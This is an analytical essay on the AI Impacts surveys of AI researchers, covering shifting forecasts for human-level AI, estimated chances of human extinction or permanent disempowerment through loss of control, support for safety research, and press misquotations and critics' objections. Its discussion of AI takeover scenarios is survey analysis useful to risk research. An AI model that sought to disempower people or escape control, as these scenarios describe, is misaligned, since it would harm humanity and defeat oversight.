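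The biggest changes were in forecasts of distant events. A task ten years away can't move 12 years closer, so it helps to compare proportions too. The aggregate predicted wait fell by a little over a third for both HLMI and FAOL. A proportional fall for a task ten years away would have been three or four years, but the average fall for the tasks was only about two.

The researchers brought forward their forecasts for distant milestones by more than those for nearer ones. This may be because of how people choose numbers. Someone asked when machines will be able to do every job probably picks a round number, such as 50 or 100 years, rather than calculating an answer. If recent news makes her feel that everything is closer, the next round number down may be half as big. She has a better idea of what is missing for a task she expects in six or seven years, so she makes a smaller correction. On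 this view, the 48-year shift in the FAOL forecast mostly reflects a change of mood, expressed in round numbers.

Respondents may also have had a good reason to expect HLMI sooner. Language models improved by becoming more general, so that one system could handle translation, essays and code. A researcher could reasonably conclude that machines will need fewer separate breakthroughs than she had thought, which would bring her forecast for HLMI forward much more than her forecast for any single task. The forecast for automating the job of AI researcher fits this explanation, because these systems can write code and explain papers. Respondents also know that job better than any other on the list.

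The unchanged date for mathematical theorems fits neither explanation well. The task was one of the most distant, so its date should have moved a lot if people were shortening every long wait. It is also a test of general reasoning, so the other explanation predicts a change too. But the interval for the change runs from a wait seven years longer to one seven years shorter, so the real change may have been substantial in either direction.

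Two results suggest that the change was fairly broad, and not just caused by a few people who had expected HLMI centuries from now bringing their dates closer. First, the wait for a 10% chance of HLMI fell from seven years to four, a similar proportion to the fall for a 50% chance. This early part of the curve depends mostly on people who expect HLMI soon, so it would hardly have changed if only those few had moved. Second, the trimmed average, which leaves out the most extreme sceptics, also fell by 12.5 years. Neither result shows how many people moved.

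### ChatGPT and the public letters

AI Impacts called the time between the two surveys "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in March 2023. That same month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Many well-known researchers signed one or both.

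The timing suggests that these events caused the shift. The HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one. But the survey can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the public debate. A researcher may have tried GPT-4 and been surprised by it, which would be new evidence about the technology. She may also have adjusted her answer just to match respected colleagues, who were suddenly talking about human-level AI as something near.

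The answers about past progress give a small reason to doubt that respondents brought their forecasts forward because they had watched their own fields speed up. The share who said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time there rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, and both figures were below the 67% recorded in 2016. Perhaps the surprise came from large language models, and most respondents work on something else. The question also covers a person's whole time in the field, so one remarkable year might not change the answer.

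The median answers to all three questions about whether AI would improve explosively after reaching human level were the same in 2022 and 2023. Respondents expected HLMI sooner, but there was little sign that they had changed their views about what would follow it.

The best evidence of whether researchers changed their minds would be the same people's answers in both years, because differences in sampling could not explain a change in those answers. Some people probably took both surveys, since Grace and colleagues write that many researchers had taken an earlier edition. However, they publish no comparison of individual answers. They also never asked respondents why they chose a date or whether their answer had changed.

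If the 2022 survey influenced respondents in 2023, it made the drop smaller. They may have known the 2022 result, because newspapers had reported it and the 2023 invitation linked to past surveys. That result was a date of about 2059, so anyone who used it as a starting point would have given a later answer than they otherwise would have.

### Other forecasters

If a quirk of the questionnaire had caused the drop, forecasters who never saw it would not have changed their predictions. The best-known alternative source of forecasts is Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. It has a long-running question about when someone will develop and announce the first general AI system. For this question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 2039 from a literature review published in January 2023, and a median of 2031 that they looked up in January 2025.

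Metaculus users' forecast for artificial general intelligence also moved much closer, from about 16 years away to about six. The readings don't match the dates of the two surveys, so they can't show how much the forecast moved between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. They do show that people outside the AI Impacts mailing list also changed their forecasts. Since then the Metaculus forecast has stopped getting earlier. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on artificial general intelligence gave October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

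The Metaculus date is earlier than the ESPAI dates partly because its question is easier. A general AI system has to pass a set of tests, whereas HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The size and direction of the changes in the forecasts are therefore more useful than the gap between their dates.

Other forecasts suggest that AI researchers were moving toward dates that other forecasters had already given. The same 2023 review lists a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, and 2040 from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had updated her estimate in 2022. The surveyed researchers' median was about two decades later than these in the 2022 survey (2060) and less than a decade later in the 2023 survey (2047). Only the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, whose median in 2021 was 2060, was close to the 2022 survey's date.

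Forecasts from explicit models were mostly later. One that compares AI training with the computation in biological systems had a median of 2052. A model of whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) gave 2064. Others gave dates after 2100, including one after 3000. The 2023 drop therefore brought the survey closer to other people's judgement and further from most of the models. Being closer to other people's judgement is a weak reason to trust the new date, because the forecasters and the researchers had all seen the same chatbots and read the same news, and could all have overreacted.

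### The 2024 survey as a test

If the 2023 answers were a passing reaction to ChatGPT, the date should have moved back towards 2060 once the novelty wore off. The fourth edition, from December 2024, gives some evidence on this, because by then people had had two years to get used to chatbots.

The date did not drift back, according to the figures in the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

| 50% year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
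|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) | 2042 (18 years) |
| FAOL | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

The HLMI date moved another five years earlier and the FAOL date another 18. The forecast wait fell by about a quarter for HLMI and about a fifth for FAOL, compared with more than a third for each between 2022 and 2023. The gap between the two dates narrowed from 69 years to 56.

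The team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. According to Portfolio.hu, 2,052 people answered, a response rate of 10%, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. The other 472, nearly a quarter of the respondents, had been invited by mistake, so the original list must have contained many wrong names. AI Impacts describes the 2024 edition on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, since the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents.

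The further five-year move is probably larger than chance would produce, but this calculation rests on several guesses. On the 2023 curve, the chance of HLMI by 2042 was probably between 40% and 44%. In 2024 it was 50%, a rise of 6 to 10 percentage points. If about 60% of the 1,580 people got the HLMI question, as in 2023, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages is about 3 percentage points.

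The falling response rate is a bigger problem. It was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, which makes it easier for enthusiasts to dominate the results. The HLMI date has moved earlier each time the response rate has fallen, but not in proportion. It moved one year earlier when the rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, and 13 years earlier when the rate fell to 15% in 2023.

Another change in the sample probably pushed the forecast later, even though the forecast moved earlier overall. Portfolio.hu reports the study's assessment that the survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Company researchers seem likely to expect HLMI sooner than academics do, so having fewer of them in the sample would make the forecast later.

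The 2024 result makes it unlikely that the 2023 drop was a fluke or a few months of excitement. It doesn't show that the researchers were right to change their minds, because AI kept improving and stayed in the news throughout 2024, and both could have kept expectations high. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the 2042 forecast reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

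## How good or bad did respondents expect advanced AI to be?

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was more likely to be good for humanity than bad. Yet 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome (the survey's example was human extinction). Many respondents gave both answers, so quoting either figure alone is misleading.

### The long-run value of HLMI

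Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point before dividing 100% among its five possible long-run impacts, so their answers are conditional on HLMI being built. For example, a researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI is ever built, and a 10% chance of disaster if it is, should answer 10%, even though she thinks the overall chance of an HLMI disaster is only 5%.

The 2016 medians below come from the 2018 article by Grace and colleagues. The other figures come from AI Impacts' web reports on the 2022 and 2023 editions, which include the 2016 means alongside the 2022 results.

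| Long-run impact | 2016 median (mean) | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% (27%) | 10% (24%) | 10% (23%) |
| On balance good | 25% (30%) | 20% (26%) | 25% (29%) |
| More or less neutral | 20% (20%) | 15% (18%) | 20% (21%) |
| On balance bad | 10% (14%) | 10% (17%) | 15% (18%) |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% (9%) | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |

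The means in each edition add up to 100%, apart from rounding, but the medians don't, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person.

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, from 20% to 10%, but the mean fell only from 27% to 24%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest loss of optimism can move the median from one round number to the next. The combined mean for the two good outcomes fell from 57% in 2016 to 50% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023, so optimism declined by much less than half overall.

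The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three editions, but the distribution of answers changed. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance, so the median would have been 10% if a few more people had done so. Another 25% gave it no chance. In 2023, the share who gave it at least 10% fell to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, its 2016 level.

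This worry fell in 2023, even though many prominent researchers signed a public statement about extinction that year. Part of the reason may be that some people abandoned the 2022 survey without answering the question. Only 559 of that year's 738 respondents answered it, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If half of the other 179 had answered 0% and the rest had answered like everyone else, the 2022 share would have been 42% instead of 48%. Nobody knows how they would have answered, but the 2022 respondents may have been less pessimistic than the results suggest.

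Senior researchers gave similar answers to junior ones. In 2023, 59% of respondents with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, according to AI Impacts. The share was somewhat lower among respondents who had spent longer in their field, at 51% after ten years and 48% after twenty.

### Optimists who also worry

Grace and colleagues found that 48% of the respondents in 2023 who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Among all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

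More than half of the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance still expected HLMI to turn out well on balance. Of all respondents, 68% were optimists in this sense, and 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They made up about 33% of all respondents, out of the 58% who gave at least 5%.

These views are consistent. A patient can expect an operation to go well and still think a 5% risk of dying is serious. Grace and colleagues add that many respondents who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. Those answers are consistent too, since someone who is very unsure might put 45% on good outcomes and 40% on bad ones.

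In 2023, 55% of the 671 respondents who got the question said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", compared with 59% in 2022. AI Impacts did not specify which people or which concerns, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind. A researcher can think that most of the public worries about the wrong things and still see a real danger from AI.

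Respondents to the 2023 survey also rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The highest-ranked scenarios mostly involved people misusing AI. For example, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Scenarios in which a powerful AI system has the wrong goals ranked lower, though each of the 11 scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern according to more than 30% of respondents. The ratings don't distinguish concern about how likely a scenario is from concern about how bad it would be.

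### Extinction and disempowerment

The extinction questions were more specific than "extremely bad", which could mean many things. Each respondent got only one version. The general version was about AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control version was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI. The 100-year version, new in 2023, added a time limit to the general version.

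| Version | Answers in 2022 | Median in 2022 | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 | Gave at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year | Not in the survey | – | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave *more than* 10%, but elsewhere they write "at least 10%". "At least" must be right, because if 51% of people had given more than 10% in the control version, its median would be above 10%.

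The question wording behind all of these figures covers disempowerment as well as extinction. If machines one day made every important decision, and people lived on in comfort but could never take back control, a respondent could reasonably count this as permanent and severe disempowerment. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace explains that the team wanted to include scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive.

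As a result, nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer is for extinction. Grace thinks there is some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments, and AI researchers she has come across often seem more concerned about other problems than about extinction. She also warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can be misleading. The figures have been controversial since they came out, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes them.

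A separate study gives a rough idea of how respondents might have answered about extinction alone. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues, who study forecasting, collected estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The experts' median isn't far below the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, but the group was small, and its true median could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%.

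The answers to the control version are also illogically high. This version describes a special case of the general one but had the higher median in both years. AI Impacts suggested that the 2022 result could be due to chance, since different people had answered the two versions, or to the representativeness heuristic, a tendency to find a specific story more likely than a general one because it is easier to picture.

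The larger 2023 sample makes chance a less likely explanation. The means of the control and general versions differed by 3.2 percentage points. If individual answers have a standard deviation of about 25 points, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 2.3 points only about one time in 20. People probably give a higher number when the question suggests how the disaster would happen. The individual percentages are therefore imprecise, and it would be unwise to rely much on the difference between 5% and 10%.

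The mean was 14.4% with a limit of 100 years and 16.2% without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Taken literally, these answers mean that nearly nine tenths of the danger falls within the next century. But many respondents may have already had the next few decades in mind, or paid little attention to the limit.

The gap between these questions and the one about the value of HLMI is larger. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, but the means for extinction or disempowerment were between 14% and 19%. One would expect the opposite, since "extremely bad" seems to be the broader category. Some respondents may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. Another likely reason is that people give a smaller number when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider one disaster by itself.

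In 2023 the median answer to each of AI Impacts' four questions was at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. The median was 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them more gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

### The 2024 answers on extinction

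The fourth edition, from December 2024, had higher figures. According to Portfolio.hu, the median for the general version was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. The mean across all three versions was 18.2%, based on 1,489 answers. Of these respondents, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also reports a mean of 18% and a median of 10%.

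The doubling of the median overstates the change. Combining the three versions in the 2023 data gives a mean of about 16.6%, with about 47% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance. By 2024 the mean had risen by less than two points and the share by about four. This took the share past one half, so the median moved up to 10%, the next popular round number.

Even this small rise may not reflect a change of opinion. The response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two editions, and worried people may have been more likely to respond than others. An increase of about 17% in their response rate relative to everyone else's would be enough to move the share from 47% to 51%.

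### Support for safety research

Respondents agreed much more about safety research than about the risks. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize safety research compared with how much it does now.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% | 22% |
| More | 35% | 35% | 36% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% | 34% |
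| Number of answers | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |

The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Portfolio.hu reports 72% for the fourth edition. Nearly all of the increase since 2016 was in the strongest answer, "much more", which rose from 14% to about a third.

Most of this change probably happened long before ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of machine learning researchers already wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. However, the survey defined safety more broadly, to include making AI systems more robust and trustworthy, which is easier to support than research aimed mainly at reducing risks.

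People can want more safety research without fearing extinction. The examples of such research in the AI Impacts question include making models easier to understand and proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. Someone who worries only about faulty medical software could answer "much more". The question also leaves out what society would have to give up, and people tend to support more of a good thing when it seems to involve no tradeoff.

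The survey asked about Stuart Russell's argument that a capable AI system may do exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% considered it more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 30% considered it less valuable. These answers suggest that support for safety research has limits, perhaps because some respondents think it is too early to make progress on a problem of future systems.

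### The preferred speed of progress

Researchers were divided about whether AI progress should slow down. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 of them which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The difference between 35% and 38% could easily be due to chance in a sample this size.

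Only 5% of respondents chose "much slower" progress, while 16% chose "much faster". In the fourth edition, the shares for slower and faster progress were both 34%, and the share for "much slower" had risen to 9%.

Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes the common objection that slowing down would make careful developers fall behind reckless ones. So a researcher who chose "somewhat slower" could still oppose a slowdown limited to her own country or company.

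## How were the surveys received, and do the criticisms hold?

Journalists first covered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) for its forecast dates. Since 2023, people have mostly quoted it on human extinction, often inaccurately, and critics are right to complain about several of these quotations. Their objections to the survey itself are more mixed. Some cast doubt on the exact percentages and dates, but few could explain why the forecasts changed between editions.

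### How the extinction figure spread

The results of the 2016 survey came out in 2017, a year before the journal article. Grace and colleagues report that their paper ranked 16th among that year's most discussed articles on a list by Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in the news and on social media. Outlets including the BBC, *New Scientist* and *The Economist* covered it. The abstract dealt only with when AI would reach various milestones. It did not mention that respondents gave a median chance of 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

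The 2022 survey became famous for the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), which the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended, says people had been spreading this claim since the end of 2022.

One of the first prominent uses of the 2022 survey was in a talk in New York in March 2023 by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. They told over a hundred leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because of our inability to control AI. The mention of control shows that the figure came from the version of the extinction question about failing to control AI. That version had 162 answers and a median of 10%, so at least half of those respondents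 did answer 10% or more. But they were estimating the chance of extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Harris and Raskin mentioned only extinction.

Harris and Raskin repeated the figure on 24 March in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). Fortune (2023) covered it the same day. The essay included disempowerment this time, but it described the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" and attributed the answer to half of them. Only 162 of the 738 respondents had answered the question behind the figure. AI Impacts had invited the respondents because of their papers at two academic conferences, whether or not they worked for a company.

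The essay begins with the reader deciding whether to board a plane that half the engineers who built it think has a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. AI researchers estimating the chance of extinction have nothing comparable to the tests and records of past failures that aircraft engineers can use. Still, the argument doesn't depend much on the exact number. The median answer to the general version of the question was 5%, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing either.

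Lester Holt of *NBC Nightly News* quoted the survey more accurately that month. According to a transcript in the forum post *Video Link*, he told viewers that nearly half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". This matches the question about the long-run value of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), where 48% of the 559 respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. By citing this question, Harris and Raskin could have made almost the same point in their essay with a sample more than three times as large.

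Other writers shortened or mixed the results. Max Tegmark repeated the claim in TIME that April, writing in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023) that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction. Tegmark is the president of the Future of Life Institute, which had supported the 2016 edition. Futurism then quoted his sentence. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a different mistake in a cover story for the magazine *Jacobin* (*My Cover Story in Jacobin*). He combined "nearly half", from the question about the value of HLMI, with the definition of disempowerment from the extinction questions. The two results were similar enough that this hardly changes the number, but it pairs respondents' answer to one question with the wording of another.

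### Headlines, a profile and peer review

Press coverage of the 2023 survey focused mainly on a 5% chance of human extinction. On 4 January 2024, Semafor published *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* and the Washington Examiner published *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. The same month, Gizmodo published *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* and IT Brew published *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction*. All four articles stated the result slightly differently from the survey.

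| Outlet | What it reported | What respondents had answered |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor | A majority saw a 5% chance of an existential threat | 58% gave an extremely bad outcome *at least* 5% |
| Washington Examiner | A majority saw a 5% or greater chance of an extinction-level event | The same 58%, but extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome |
| Gizmodo | A 5% chance that AI becomes uncontrollable and wipes out humanity | The median was 10% in the version about control, which included disempowerment |
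| IT Brew | An average estimate of 5% for extinction | 5% was the median; the mean was 16.2% in the general version, which included disempowerment |

Leaving out "at least" understates how worried the researchers were, and omitting disempowerment suggests more worry about extinction than their answers can show. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, was more careful. She told *New Scientist* that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", and the New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction?* repeated the comment. The survey supports a claim about that strong, at least for the researchers who answered.

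In September 2024, TIME put Grace on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. According to her profile, *Katja Grace* (2024), researchers saw a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at almost every task by 2027, a decade earlier than in the previous survey. That date had actually moved by only two years, from 2029. The date for a 50% chance had moved by 13 years, and TIME probably applied that change to the wrong date. TIME also reported that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, but 22% of respondents wanted its priority to stay about the same and 8% wanted to lower it.

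Critics also complained that the 2022 survey had not passed peer review when people began quoting it. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025 that the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) had published the near-identical 2016 survey, so reviewers had essentially approved the method. She adds that publication is slow and costly, and that AI survey results are much more interesting early. The earlier review is a good defence of the timing forecasts, since those questions were the same in both editions. It doesn't support the extinction figure that made the 2022 survey famous, because AI Impacts added the extinction questions that year and the 2016 article's reviewers never saw them.

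JAIR published the full results of both later editions in October 2025, more than three years after the 2022 survey closed (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). Publication resolves the complaint about peer review, but reviewers can only check whether the data support the conclusions, not find out what the people who ignored the invitation think. Small errors also remained after review, such as two different dates for the 2016 forecast of full automation.

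The surveys were still being quoted inaccurately in 2026. On TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the researchers' median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The figure matches the median answer to the general version of the extinction question in the fourth edition. But that question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, and a respondent who answered 10% may have thought those futures accounted for most of the risk. Scher also added the condition "if we keep building it", while the question asked about the overall chance. Someone who expected governments to halt AI development could have given a low answer for that reason alone.

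Grace had already warned against this kind of shortening in the FAQ, noting that the two outcomes may make people think of different causes. AI Impacts is based at MIRI, so distance from the survey team can't explain Scher's version.

### The complaint about 150 people

In an interview after the March 2023 talk, the technology journalist Kara Swisher objected that Harris's figure came from a single question with "around 150 responses". Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), a long attack on Harris and his colleagues, includes the exchange and quotes the academic Noah Giansiracusa, who called the plane analogy "wildly misleading".

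The Daily Beast added that only 3% of the 4,271 people contacted, and 20% of the respondents, had answered the question. These percentages fit the 149 people who got the general version, whose median answer was 5%. The 10% median came from the 162 people who got the control version, so the critic had also looked up the wrong question.

Grace replied that the software had given this question, like most of the others, to a random group. If half of the 162 people who answered it said at least 10%, the share among everyone like the respondents was probably between 42% and 58%. That estimate is imprecise, but even 42% would be a lot of researchers.

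She also points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that nearly everyone who took the survey answered some question about extinction or similar outcomes. In the 2023 edition, 97% answered the question about the value of HLMI and 95% answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. This is less true of the 2022 edition, which Swisher was criticising. Only 311 of the 536 people who finished that survey answered either version of the extinction question.

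Swisher was right that Harris should have said how few people were behind his figure, but a much larger sample in the 2023 survey gave nearly the same result. Of the 661 people who got the control version, 51% gave at least a 10% chance.

### The people who didn't answer

A low response rate is a more serious problem than a small random group, because people choose whether to respond, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Grace defends the 2023 survey's 15% response rate by comparing it with another recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues. Their sample was 53% larger, but only 4% of the people they contacted responded, and their published account doesn't appear to describe any attempt to measure the resulting bias. The comparison shows that AI Impacts recruited well by the standards of the field, but a 15% response rate could still be too low.

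Grace calculates how much people who left partway through could have skewed the result. If the 5% of respondents who dropped out in 2023 were exactly the 5% least worried about AI, and the least worried 5% of the rest then skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is still 5%, so drop-outs can't have produced the result.

The same worst-case reasoning gives no reassurance about the people who never started the survey. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but those respondents made up about 9% of everyone with a working address. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have given at least a 5% chance, to 94%, if all of them would have. The data alone can't narrow this range, so doing that requires a judgment about how strongly opinion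 affects who takes part.

If people who give at least 5% are only 1.4 times as likely to answer as people who give less, the true share is 50%, no longer a majority. Men were about one and a half times as likely to answer as women, so a difference of this size is plausible. The share would fall below a third only if worried people were nearly three times as likely to answer. It therefore seems reasonably safe to say that a large minority of these researchers see a real danger, but less safe to say most do.

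Grace calls it "highly implausible" that people with strong concerns about AI risk produced the 5% median. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little thought had the same median as everyone else. This counts against the suspicion that activists dominated the responses, but it is less effective at ruling out a subtler bias. People can have a mild hunch about AI risk without having thought much about it, and that hunch might make them slightly more willing to spend a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire about AI.

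Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of two well-known researchers who explained in Scientific American why they hadn't taken part in 2023. She said that she generally doesn't answer e-mails from strangers asking her to do more work, and suspected that the survey therefore attracted junior people and those keen to have their voices heard. She was right that it attracted junior people, but the highly cited researchers who answered were as worried as the other respondents.

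The other was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. He disliked their focus on existential risk and compared them to those of previous years. Refusals like his could bias the results, and a vague invitation couldn't prevent his because he had read the questions before deciding.

In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had not taken part, and only 12 did so. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to avoid consequences such as more support for slowing AI down or more attention for long-term risks. Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands of people are too few to show how many others declined for that reason.

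Some of the known bias made the respondents slightly less worried, as a group, than a representative sample would have been. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to answer, and the median probability of extinction or disempowerment given by those who did answer was higher.

### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting how the technology will affect the world in fifty years. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and they weren't asked to support their answers. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

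Trained forecasters also put the chance of extinction from AI lower than AI specialists did in a project that Luckbox's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* describes. But such forecasters have usually proved themselves on events that happen within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Their lower estimate is a reason to distrust the researchers' estimate, but not enough to replace it.

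Grace mostly accepts the criticism. She and her co-authors warned against treating expert predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, a caveat that Gizmodo quoted. In the FAQ, she says the predictions vary so much that most must be rather inaccurate. If one person expects HLMI in 2030 and another in 2100, at least one of them is wrong by decades. The average could still be good, since errors in opposite directions can cancel, but the spread gives little reason to think it is.

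She argues that the guesses are still worth knowing. The survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, though it has often been assumed or claimed that none do. TIME quotes her as saying that the five loudest AI researchers on Twitter would give "quite a different picture" of what the field thinks. She also argues that every AI policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the alternative to open guesses by many informed people is hidden guesses by a few officials.

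Both arguments soundly defend the survey as a measurement of opinion, but they don't show that 5% is a good estimate of the danger. Grace acknowledges this when she recommends more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

A related worry is that people write 5% when they mean a tiny probability. Ezra Karger and colleagues gave a group of people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The probabilities for extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. A similar reduction would turn an answer of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

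Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents wrote 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant minuscule numbers. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. If careful thought made people's estimates fall sharply, she would expect the respondents who had thought most about the subject to give the lowest answers, but their answers are similar or somewhat higher.

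Her argument about rounding is convincing, but it assumes that people have a number in mind before they answer. Karger's result suggests that some don't, and that they base their answers on the scale and examples they are shown. The lightning example could have pushed answers down, and a scale from 0% to 100% could have pushed them up. AI Impacts could settle much of this by giving half of its next respondents the question in Karger's format.

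### Does asking about extinction produce worry?

Dietterich objected mainly that the questions took the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

He is right about the question on the long-run value of HLMI. Its results are conditional on HLMI existing, so quoting them as the overall chance of disaster overstates that chance. His objection doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, which ask about "future AI advances" or future systems and don't require HLMI to exist. A researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible could answer 0% to those questions.

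Respondents may be reluctant to answer 0%. They may infer that an outcome is possible because the survey asks about it, and a cautious person may write 1% or 5% to avoid sounding certain. The results give this some support, since respondents gave lower numbers when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they considered a single disaster by itself. But a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, so many were willing to rule it out.

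Grace notes in the FAQ that half of the 2023 respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction first came up. This makes the survey less one-sided than some critics suggest, but it doesn't remove the effect of the extinction question itself. AI Impacts could check for that effect with a control question that asks for the chance that some other technology, preferably one that hardly anybody fears, will cause extinction. If the median for that were also 5%, the median for AI would mean very little.

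Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. This vagueness does limit how useful the answers are to policy-makers, since two people who both write 5% may fear completely different things. But more detail would not necessarily have produced lower answers. The version of the question that named loss of control had a higher median than the general one in both 2022 and 2023.

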